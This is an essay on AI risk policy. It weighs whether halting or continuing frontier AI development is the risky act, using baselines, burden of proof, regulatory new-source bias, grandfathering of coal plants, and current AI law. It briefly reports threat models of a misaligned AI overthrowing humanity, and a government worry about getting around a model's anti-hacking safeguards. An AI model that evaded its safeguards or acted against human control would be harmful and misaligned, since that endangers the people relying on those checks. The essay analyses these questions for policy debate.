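# Is halting or continuing AI the risky act? New-source bias and the choice of baseline

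## The decision and the terms it is argued in

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train AI models that grow more capable with each generation, and they openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Nobody has built a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in every field of such work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that building one with anything like present methods would end in human extinction, and they ask nations to enforce a global ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom answers that the choice is not "between a risk-free baseline and a risky AI venture".

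Bostrom argues that the world without superintelligence is dangerous too. Some 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and he expects technologies other than AI to raise the threat to civilisation as a whole. He therefore rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette and compares it instead to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The main difference is that someone who declines to play roulette is unharmed, while a patient who declines surgery still has heart disease. The choice of comparison settles much of the disagreement before anyone estimates the danger of AI itself or considers Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, which counts only the interests of people now alive.

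### What would stop, and for how long

Continued scaling means continuing to train more capable frontier models, the most advanced of their day, with more computing power and better methods. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes current progress to better chips, longer training runs that use more chips, and improved algorithms. If a halt restricted only chips, algorithms could still improve.

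A halt is an enforced stop to the training of more capable frontier models, with existing models left in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance researchers, sets out a detailed version. States would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the single arithmetic steps a chip performs), approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. States would also restrict research into training algorithms, since models could otherwise keep improving under a fixed limit on computation. The limit is low enough to prohibit a repeat of the training run that produced the Chinese model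 DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could keep using the model itself.

Some advocates of a halt would not leave existing models in use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates restrictions on training from restrictions on post-training (further training of a model after its main run) and on inference (running a model to get answers). If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training come too late. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore extend their "Halt" to deployment. AI capabilities could also improve after training stops. In the notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that someone might find a new way of prompting an old model that makes it perform much better.

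That draft treaty is the nearest thing in the debate to a permanent ban. It counts as a ban because its duration is unlimited and it sets no date or finding on which the prohibition would lapse. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other states may still use force against it if it then works towards superintelligence. The ban may not be intended to last forever, though. The preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", a review conference would meet every three years, and Bostrom notes that the two authors seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

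A pause has a stated end, which may be a date or a finding. An open letter in March 2023 called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a much longer stop. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that for perhaps ten years manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Other proposals would end with a finding. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Scher and colleagues, who describe how such a prohibition could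 work, think it might last decades. It would effectively be a ban if scientists never reached that consensus, which is a real possibility because, as Barnett and Scher concede, the field does not yet know all the technical problems it would have to solve.

In a slowdown, developers keep training more capable models, but more slowly. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes one such plan in its scenario *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants an international deal under which several companies in several countries scale slowly, each able to see what the others are doing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, insists that slowing is different from stopping. In an essay at the end of November 2026, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training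 company's latest AI model*, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" while announcing that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks.

Advocates often combine these options. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with a pause that lasts until the government has rules under which training can resume. In a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked Congress to rein in the laboratories, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. The differences still matter to whether halting is the risky act, because a ten-year pause exposes the world to whatever dangers a halt brings for ten years, while a ban with no end date could do so indefinitely.

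### Risks with and without a record

Some dangers can be estimated reliably from past records. In developed countries, between 5 and 8 of every 10,000 healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Bostrom gives this range, citing life tables, which statisticians compile from the recorded deaths of whole populations. Insurers can use it to price policies, and next year's figure will probably be close to this year's.

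No such table exists for superintelligence because there are no cases to count. Estimates have to come from arguments that depend on open questions. A Lawfare assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three: how hard it is to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. According to the assessment, the book does not settle these questions and perhaps could not.

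People do estimate the probability of disaster. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They quote the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who spoke of 20%, and Amodei, who gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Yudkowsky and Soares think doom is almost certain. A risk is unquantifiable when nobody can defend a probability for it, or even a narrow range. People can still state a figure, as Bengio and Amodei do, but the evidence gives someone with a very different figure little reason to change it.

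One argument for a halt rests on uncertainty about the risk and doesn't require a high estimate of it. If a catastrophe would be final and nobody can put an upper limit on its probability, the argument goes, then nobody can show that the benefits outweigh it, and going ahead stakes everyone's life on a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares reason partly in this way in their draft treaty, under which states give up any work that materially advances towards superintelligence because nobody knows which step would produce it. Scher and colleagues make a different argument, which does need an estimate, when they say that even a 10% chance of extinction is far more than regulators accept in the nuclear industry.

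The symmetry objection applies the argument from missing numbers to the halt itself. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement may require military force, and war if a defiant state escalates. Scher and colleagues grant that their proposed agreement would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries more of that risk. Great powers have never policed the world's computing, so there is no record for estimating how often the attempt would end in disaster. If unquantifiable catastrophic risk is enough to rule out an option, it seems to rule out both halting and scaling, and a rule that forbids both gives no guidance. Several premises of this objection are open to dispute, and it also assumes that people measure both risks from the same baseline.

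### Baseline, default and burden of proof

A baseline is the state of affairs against which people measure an option's harms and benefits. Someone who says that an operation "adds" a risk of death is comparing it with a baseline, often without saying which one. A default is the option people follow unless someone makes a case against it, so they follow it when the comparison is inconclusive. The burden of proof is the duty to make that case, and it falls on whoever wants to depart from the default.

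Suppose a patient has taken the same tablet every day for fifteen years to keep an old illness away, but her doctor has begun to suspect that very long use harms the kidneys. Nobody has studied patients who continue beyond fifteen years or who stop this late, so she has no figure for the danger of either choice. If her baseline is continued treatment, stopping is the risky act because the illness may return. But if her baseline is taking no drug, each tablet is another dose of something that may be hurting her, and stopping only ends the exposure.

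The two descriptions differ only in which option they call "risky". The possible harms are the same, and so is everything she knows about them. In practice, the burden of proof tends to fall on whoever favors the option called risky. If treatment is the default, a doctor who suggests stopping has to give a good reason, and the patient keeps taking the tablet if the evidence is weak. If the default is to take no drug without proof of its safety, the patient stops taking it on the same weak evidence.

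People can disagree about whether to halt AI because they choose different defaults for when the evidence is inconclusive. Barnett and Scher hold that humanity should not build systems that could lead to extinction before it has "justified confidence" in a good outcome. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing this. Suppose the evidence stays inconclusive for years, too weak to justify confidence and too weak to change Amodei's mind. The world would then halt AI development under Barnett and Scher's principle and continue it under Amodei's. The two sides also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but even if they agreed on that, they would still disagree about whether to halt.

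The burden of proof can be split between the two sides. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints that Amodei suggested in September 2026, under which a model that reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be deployed. Below that level, the developer would not have to provide this evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty is much stricter. It would require states to presume that any unauthorised AI development that breaches its limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever purpose the developer gives.

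The word "default" can be confusing because writers on AI also use it for a forecast. When Barnett and Scher write of the "default trajectory", or Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, of the "default path", they are warning about what will happen if nobody intervenes. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the slowdown plan, similarly told Axios that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". None of them is suggesting that the present course deserves the benefit of the doubt just because it is the present course, a claim that would need a separate argument.

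### Judging the new, and deciding what is new

The debate conflates two questions. The first is whether people judge new things too strictly. The legal scholar Peter Huber argued that regulators do. New-source bias is the habit of holding a new source of risk to a stricter standard than an existing source of equal or greater risk. Critics of a halt say its advocates judge AI with the same bias. The second question is whether halting or continuing counts as the new thing, and being right about the bias does not answer it.

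If the critics are right that people are too hard on new risks, that helps the case for continued scaling only if scaling is the new risk. Scaling is new in one sense, since each larger model may have abilities and faults that nobody has yet observed. But companies have been training larger models for years, and no one has ever imposed a worldwide halt on a technology of this kind. Barnett and Scher themselves say that history offers no perfect analogy. Someone who sees the halt as the new risk can accept the complaint about new-source bias and conclude that people have been too hard on halting. Someone who thinks new risks should be treated more strictly can use that view against either option, depending on which one they see as new.

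## How regulatory law treats new hazards more strictly than old ones

The complaint that regulators judge new things too strictly comes from American law on health, safety and pollution, and predates the dispute over halting AI by decades. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that Congress uses one procedure for hazards people already live with and a much harsher one for new hazards. He thought this made the country less safe, because the harsher procedure keeps out new products that would replace more dangerous old ones.

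### Standard setting and screening

Under standard setting, the procedure for old risks, a business can operate as it likes until a federal agency orders it to be safer. Huber's main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces. Screening, which Congress mostly uses for new risks, requires a business to get permission first. For instance, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new food additive. The government also screens aircraft and nuclear power plants, while it sets standards for cars and coal burning.

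Under standard setting, the agency has to start the process, so an old hazard stays legal if the agency never does. Under screening, a new product stays off the market until the company applies and the agency approves it.

The burden of proof also depends on whether a hazard is old or new. OSHA planned to bar employers from bringing a chemical that caused cancer in test animals into a workplace unless they could prove that some level of exposure was safe. Its limit on benzene, an industrial chemical, reflected the same thinking. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against the benzene limit and held that OSHA must show that a standard would reduce a "significant risk". Huber points out that the FDA never has to show such a risk when it turns down an additive. It can say that it doesn't know whether the additive is dangerous and that the applicant has not proved it safe.

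Suppose tests on two chemicals are equally inconclusive, but factories have used one for forty years and the other is new. The old chemical stays in use because a standard-setting agency must show a significant risk before restricting it, and the tests don't show one. A screening agency keeps the new chemical out of use because the applicant cannot show that it is safe.

Screening also makes the company pay for the research. Huber describes a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests before the government will license it. If the manufacturer expects to make only $19 million from the pesticide, it will never apply for a license, even if the pesticide is safe. Large products can absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones, so he thought screening pushed companies towards bigger nuclear plants and pesticides that kill a wider range of insects. Under standard setting, the agency pays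 for the research and tends to concentrate on the largest targets.

Delay hurts a company waiting for a licence, because it earns nothing from its research while its patents get closer to expiring. But a company waiting for an agency to write a standard benefits, because it can postpone the cost of complying, perhaps indefinitely with good legal help.

Huber thought the most important difference was how the law treated cost. The law required OSHA's standards to be "feasible", and in the 1981 cotton-dust case the Supreme Court took this to mean that the expense must not threaten the industry as a whole. It therefore upheld a standard under which, by OSHA's own estimate, 15% of textile workers would still have byssinosis, the lung disease at issue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, did not have to consider the economic cost of refusing a licence to a nuclear plant, and Huber thought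 the law might even forbid the Commission to consider it.

Congress wrote the same division into the law on industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to screen new chemicals but only to set standards for those already in use. This screening was weaker than the FDA's, because a manufacturer had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production but could normally go ahead if the agency did nothing. Congress made the law stricter for both old and new chemicals in 2016. The EPA now has to reach a finding on the risk of each new chemical before production can begin. It also has to review existing chemicals in order of priority and decide whether each one poses an unreasonable risk. It can't consider cost in making that decision, but it does consider cost when choosing restrictions. The amendment narrowed the gap, but an existing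 chemical still generally stays on sale while the EPA reviews it, whereas a new one has to wait.

### Whether a new product adds a risk or replaces one

Huber thought the whole system rested on the false assumption that new products add to the risks people already face. In his view, most replace existing products. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, seemed to carry some risk, but Congress passed a special act to keep it legal. The FDA then took ten years to approve a newer sweetener, aspartame. The agency had to find that aspartame met a fixed level of safety, and could not lawfully have approved it just for being safer than saccharin.

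The FDA also banned a type of plastic bottle because small amounts of a cancer-causing substance leached into the drink. The alternative was glass, and glass bottles of fizzy drink sometimes exploded. These explosions injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic bottles arrived, but the FDA had no legal power to compare the two kinds of bottle. Huber proposed that a single agency regulate all products that do the same job, such as all sources of electricity, and compare their risks.

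These cases show that banning a new product can leave people worse off, but not how often it does. Huber claimed that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace, but he supported this with examples rather than a count. A new product can also add risk by creating uses that nobody had before. His argument can also mislead if people apply it only to the harm that regulation does. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz (2002) point out that regulation also has helpful side effects, which risk tradeoff analysts tend to leave out. For instance, limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide.

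Bostrom's case for superintelligence resembles Huber's case for aspartame, because both want people to compare a new risk with the old ones it might remove. Bostrom's argument works only if advanced AI would remove the old risks and there is some way to compare them with the new one. When critics told Huber that many risks are impossible to measure, he replied, "You cannot rationally control what you cannot measure." That is a fair answer for sweeteners, which scientists can test on rats, but it helps little with the choice about AI, where neither side can defend a probability for either risk.

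### New Source Review

The clearest evidence on what happens when the law spares old hazards comes from New Source Review, a part of the US Clean Air Act that covers power plants and factories. In 1970 Congress limited how much sulphur dioxide large new coal boilers could release. Sulphur dioxide harms the lungs and contributes to acid rain. In 1977 Congress went much further, requiring anyone building a large boiler to generate electricity for sale to get a permit and remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide that the coal would otherwise produce (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022, *Still your grandfather's boiler*).

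In practice this meant installing a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas. For a 100-megawatt boiler, a scrubber cost between $25 million and $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. Between 2002 and 2014, getting a permit for a new coal boiler took more than 16 months on average. In areas with poor air quality, the owner generally also had to secure a matching emissions cut elsewhere.

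Existing boilers were exempt from these requirements, an arrangement known as grandfathering. Their owners could usually avoid the cost of a scrubber, although the boilers were still subject to state sulphur rules and to a national trading scheme, introduced in 1990, that put a price on emissions.

A plant lost its exemption if the owner made a major modification that increased its emissions. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement did not count. According to the Cato Institute's *New Source Review*, Congress never specified how large a modification had to be, and the EPA preferred to decide case by case in informal talks with owners. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005), a survey of the economic research, explains why even a helpful upgrade was risky for an owner. Regulators compared a plant's actual emissions before the change with its projected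 emissions afterwards. A plant that burns fuel more efficiently is cheaper to run, so it will probably run for more hours and its projected emissions may rise. The owner could then face the full requirements for a new plant, even if the upgrade would have reduced pollution across the region.

Legislators in 1977 expected the exemption to run out on its own, because they thought coal units would last about thirty years. More than 40% of the coal boilers active that year were still operating in 2018. According to court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the generating unit.

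An invented example shows why an owner might do this. An old plant releases 10 units of pollution a year and costs $50 million a year to run, rising by $500,000 each year as the plant wears out. A new plant would release 3 units and cost $45 million a year, including construction. With no rule, the owner replaces the old plant immediately and emissions fall from 10 units to 3. Now suppose a rule leaves old plants alone but requires new ones to cut their emissions to 1 unit, which adds $10 million a year. The new plant would then cost $55 million a year, so the owner keeps the old one for ten years, until its annual cost also reaches $55 million.

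During those ten years, the rule causes 7 extra units of pollution a year, or 70 in total. Once the new plant opens, the rule cuts pollution by 2 units a year, so it takes another 35 years to offset the extra 70. If the old plant had worn out faster and the delay had been only two years, the rule would have offset the extra pollution nine years after it took effect.

The harm also depends on the baseline. While the old plant survives, the exemption and the strict standard together add 7 units a year compared with having no rule, and 9 compared with a rule that holds both plants to 1 unit.

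Stavins sets out the general theory in terms of machines. Let NR be a machine's yearly net revenue before maintenance, C(t) the cost of maintaining it at age t, r the interest rate, M its purchase price and T the age at which the owner retires it. A firm buys a new machine if its discounted earnings at least cover the price:

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

Under perfect competition, the firm keeps the machine until C(T) = NR, when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. A rule that applies only to new machines raises their price, M. Firms then stop buying them until net revenue has risen enough to cover the higher price, perhaps because the product has become scarcer. Old machines also earn this higher net revenue, so their owners retire them later.

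### What the studies found

Stricter exhaust limits can raise some emissions at first, because they make new cars more expensive and some drivers keep their old cars, which pollute more. In a 1982 study that Stavins summarises, the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated how strongly car sales and scrapping respond to prices, then combined this with a separate estimate of how much the American limits of 1981 added to the cost of a new car. He calculated that the limits would reduce sales by 2 to 5% over five years. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1% higher than without the new limits and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2% higher, while nitrogen oxides would fall throughout. He projected that by 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5% lower and hydrocarbons 15% lower.

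Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, looked for the same effect in fuel economy standards. They found that when used cars rise in value by 1%, owners scrap about 0.7% fewer of them. As a result, a substantial share of the expected fuel savings, 13 to 16%, is lost.

Power plants last much longer than cars, so a delay in replacing them should do more damage. The older studies support this only in part. Maloney and Brady found in 1988 that stricter air regulation was associated with less investment in new plants, and concluded that the delay had held back environmental improvement. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue estimated in 1993 that regulation had raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but they mostly found no significant effect of a plant's age on its emissions. Stavins suggests that newer plants may not have been much cleaner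 at the time, since coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. The 1988 and 1993 studies both measured the strictness of regulation by how much state air agencies spent, which is only a rough guide to the extra burden on new plants.

The results for other industries are mixed. Becker and Henderson found that New Source Review led to fewer new plants in several industries between 1963 and 1992. In organic chemicals, the exemption kept open old plants that would otherwise have been unprofitable. But in 1999, Levinson found no significant relationship between grandfathering and the age of facilities in commercial printing and paint manufacturing.

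Owners also changed how they used and maintained their plants. Stanton found in 1993 that utilities used plants subject to the new rules less than exempt ones, because scrubbers were expensive to run. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that capital spending fell at old plants that risked losing their exemption when the EPA enforced the modification rule more aggressively, but they found no discernible effect on emissions. The threat of losing the exemption may even have reduced emissions. Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, studied plants just before the government sued their owners over unpermitted modifications. Emissions fell by about 10% where the probability of a lawsuit was one standard deviation higher.

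*Plant vintages, grandfathering, and environmental policy* (Heutel, 2011) models how the owners of power-plant boilers decide when to scrap them and how much pollution to remove. Heutel estimated the model from data on real boilers and used it to simulate other policies. According to Bialek and colleagues, he found that the exemptions from the 1970 standards increased old boilers' lifespan and emissions.

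The newest study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), compares boilers exempt from New Source Review with boilers that had to comply. Exempt boilers are usually older, so the study adjusts for age, as well as for size and state sulphur rules. It also draws on differences in how the rules applied to boilers of different sizes and uses. It finds that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and led owners to run each boiler for around 1,150 more hours a year.

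Bialek-Gregory and colleagues put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The study's 2022 draft put it at up to $65 billion, so the effect on retirement deserves more confidence than the dollar estimate. Richard Revesz, one of the researchers, had criticised the exemption for years before the study came out.

It is less clear how much of the pollution comes from delayed retirement. Synapse Energy Economics' *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998), a consultancy report for state utility regulators, estimated that the exemption saved existing coal plants roughly $9 billion a year. It also estimated that holding all coal plants to new-plant standards would have cut their sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions by about 75% but closed few of them. If that is right, the exemption did harm mainly by letting old plants run without pollution controls.

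All this is good evidence that exempting old power plants was worse than treating old and new alike. The evidence that strict rules for new sources are worse than no rules is much weaker. Gruenspecht found this effect only for some pollutants and only for a few years, and Stavins concludes that it occurs in "some limited cases". Critics of a halt who cite this research to argue against restricting AI would need to establish the stronger conclusion, because most of them are not proposing equally strict rules for whatever AI would replace.

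### Whether "bias" is the right word

The exemption for old coal boilers is a clear case of new-source bias, because old boilers without scrubbers polluted more than the new ones that faced stricter rules. Many other cases are harder to judge because nobody has compared the old risk with the new one.

A gap between two standards also doesn't show which of them is wrong. Huber concluded that the law was too strict with new products. In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016), Revesz and Jack Lienke blame the exemption of existing plants for grave and lasting harm to public health. On their view, the law was too lenient with old plants and should regulate them more strictly. Both conclusions are consistent with the same studies.

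Political pressure can produce the gap even when legislators understand the risks and have no irrational fear of new things. Huber thought Congress underestimated what people lose when products are kept off the market, because people do not notice the benefits of a product they have never had. Owners of old plants, however, notice immediately when a rule costs them money, and they complain. Stavins adds that established companies can profit from strict rules for new plants, which make it harder for competitors to enter the market. In the 1960s, Californian car owners successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution controls to their existing cars, but nobody could organise on behalf of future buyers.

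Stricter treatment of new sources can also be sensible. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one. If removing a unit of pollution costs $1 million at a new plant and $5 million at an old one, regulators can cut more pollution for the same money by demanding more of the new plant. Stavins accepts this argument in the short term but objects that it ignores the possibility that owners will respond by canceling the new plant and keeping the old one.

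Regulating new sources more strictly doesn't always save money. Stavins cites a study by Swift of efficient gas turbines that supply both heat and electricity. The turbines were already clean, but New Source Review required controls that cost more than $25,000 for each ton of pollution removed, 25 to 75 times the cost of removing a ton from existing sources. Huber replied to the argument from cost that lost opportunities are real losses too. For example, patients go without drugs they need, which other countries have already approved, while they wait for the American licence.

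Another defence is that people know less about new hazards. Huber answered that they often know little about old ones, including asbestos and wood fires. He also rejected the idea that the risk of a rare catastrophe justifies special caution about new technology, since old technology causes catastrophes too.

Huber's answer on information is only partly convincing. Scientists may not know exactly how dangerous wood smoke is, but people have burned wood for so long that its yearly death toll cannot be vastly higher than anyone suspects. A new technology has no such record, so its danger could be. Huber warned that people easily overestimate a risk before anyone has died of it, but they can underestimate it just as easily. He was right, though, that early regulation keeps people from discovering a technology's benefits as well as its harms. He noted that people who campaigned to ban vaccination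 were probably not thinking about the eventual eradication of smallpox.

Defenders of the exemption also expected pollution to fall as cleaner plants replaced old ones. This is plausible for equipment that wears out quickly, and Gruenspecht's figures for cars eventually support it. Relying on replacement worked badly for coal boilers, whose owners could keep them running for decades and had a financial reason to do so.

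The fairness argument for grandfathering is that a government should not change the rules after companies have invested under them. Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, reports this defence but criticises grandfathering for inviting companies to seek special favours. Fairness might justify giving owners time to adapt or compensating them, but it is a weaker reason for an exemption with no end date, particularly when the people who breathe the pollution never agreed to it.

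Gillette and Krier (1990), in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, criticised the conclusions of Huber and others. By then the dispute had widened to what Huber called public risks, mass-produced hazards, such as those of nuclear power, that individuals cannot understand or control. Huber held that people fear such risks too much and that courts make matters worse by sharing this fear. Some who agreed with him wanted judges to defer to expert agencies.

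Gillette and Krier point out that the claim that new technology is safer rests on counting expected deaths and illnesses. Ordinary people may mean more than this by "risk", and the critics assumed without argument that this broader view was wrong. Gillette and Krier also doubt that agencies would do better than courts. They judge that those who wanted to give experts sweeping powers had "utterly failed to carry a reasonable burden of proof".

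That conclusion itself depends on a default. Gillette and Krier do not claim that the existing arrangements are the best possible, but they would keep those arrangements until a reformer makes a good enough case for change. Huber could have replied that a system that keeps out safer products does not deserve this protection. Their criticism concerns what people should conclude from the double standard and who should have the power to correct it, so it does not undermine his account of the statutes.

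### New technologies that nobody screens

Huber's account applies to new products that need a licence. Many new technologies do not need one, and *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley 2016) argues that agencies predictably fail to regulate these while it is still politically possible. An agency that wants to write a rule has to publish a proposal, respond to comments, weigh costs against benefits and defend the result in court. This takes information that nobody has when a technology first appears, so the agency waits. Meanwhile the companies grow, people get used to the product, and by the time there is enough evidence for a rule, the industry is powerful enough to block it.

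Wansley's main examples are fracking (the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock) and e-cigarettes. When he wrote, regulators did not know whether fracking contaminated groundwater or whether e-cigarettes helped smokers quit. He considers the evidence on autonomous vehicles only suggestive, and he acknowledges that he can prove his general claim only through examples. He chose cases in which regulation came late, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

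Wansley and Huber can both be right, because how strictly the law treats a new technology depends on whether a licensing law already covers it. If one does, the company has to prove that its product is safe. If none does, an agency has to justify each restriction, much as OSHA had to with benzene, and the technology gets the lenient treatment that Huber associated with old risks. It may then become an old risk before anyone regulates it.

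To prevent this, Wansley would let agencies impose temporary moratoria on risky new technologies while running experiments to find out how dangerous they are. An agency would not have to prove its case first, but it would have to write a rule or lift the moratorium when the experiments ended. He doubts this would suit every hazard. Some harms take decades to appear, which is too long for a temporary moratorium, and for catastrophic risks a randomised experiment may be neither feasible nor ethical.

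## Whether AI is held to the stricter standard

Many people who want to halt AI say they support technology and economic growth, with AI as the only exception. They argue that no other technology, except perhaps nuclear weapons, could end the human species. If AI is more dangerous than the things people already live with, the exception is not new-source bias. Critics of this exception therefore have to show that AI is less exceptional than it seems.

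### The argument that AI's risks are not unique

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher), makes two arguments against the exception, one of them economic. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates about tenfold or more. AI would then drive nearly all innovation, and stopping it would amount to stopping technology in general. Barnett compares a pause today to a pause in 1880 on electricity, a single technology that most later ones came to depend on.

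In his other argument, Barnett grants that human extinction is technically a new risk but argues that people have faced the end of their world many times. To a tribe of hunter-gatherers, the tribe and its way of life were the world, and the spread of farming brought war, slavery and population replacement that wiped out whole cultures. People today don't see this as the end of everything valuable, because they count the rest of humanity as part of the world. Barnett expects future generations to count digital minds as well. He predicts that humans and AIs will live together peacefully, but he thinks even a violent end for humanity would be a kind of tragedy that technology has caused before.

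In *This Time Is Always Different*, the economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from history. He argues that most of the huge changes of the past few centuries were unprecedented in some respect, so being unprecedented does not set AI apart. Opponents have often blocked a change in one region, and those regions did badly on average. Hanson would therefore resist a new technology only if he had concrete reasons to expect it to be worse than earlier ones.

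Barnett's electricity comparison shows that halting AI could be very expensive, but not that the danger is ordinary, since a technology can be both the main source of growth and unusually dangerous. The comparison may also overstate the cost, because existing models would stay in use during a halt and businesses would keep finding uses for them. However, limits on chips would also slow the training of robots.

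The hunter-gatherer comparison is weaker as evidence of bias. Barnett needs to show that AI's risk is no greater than risks people already accept, but he argues only that it is of the same kind. The farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers were human, and billions of people are alive today because farming spread, whereas no people would be left if AI killed everyone. Barnett can reply that AIs would take their place, but this depends on a view about the value of digital minds that many people reject, and rejecting it is not a bias against new things. Hunter-gatherers who foresaw what farming would do to them would also have had good reason to resist it.

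Hanson's record cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. It also contains few of the changes that opponents blocked for good reasons, since nobody found out how badly those would have gone. And the regions that did badly were falling behind neighbours who went ahead, which could not happen under a global halt. Still, Hanson's request for concrete reasons is fair, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer some, such as the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Judging whether these reasons are good enough requires evidence about AI, which an accusation of bias does not provide.

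### What the law requires of frontier models

Calls to treat AI strictly don't show that it is treated strictly. Drugs, airliners and reactors go through screening, but in most places nobody needs permission to train or release a frontier model.

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive AI law, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act comes closest to screening in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls a safety function in a lift. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, which in many cases the provider carries out itself. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments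 adopted in July, postponed the start of these rules to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Developers have to disclose how they manage severe risks and report what goes wrong, which is far less than a drug company has to do. In November 2026 California published recommendations, not yet enacted, for further legislation, including safety standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

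The federal government has no licensing statute for AI models either. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the arrangement as voluntary. The order expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

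The government's action ten days later was closer to licensing. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic then disabled both for all customers. Officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that they lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes the Commerce secretary saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

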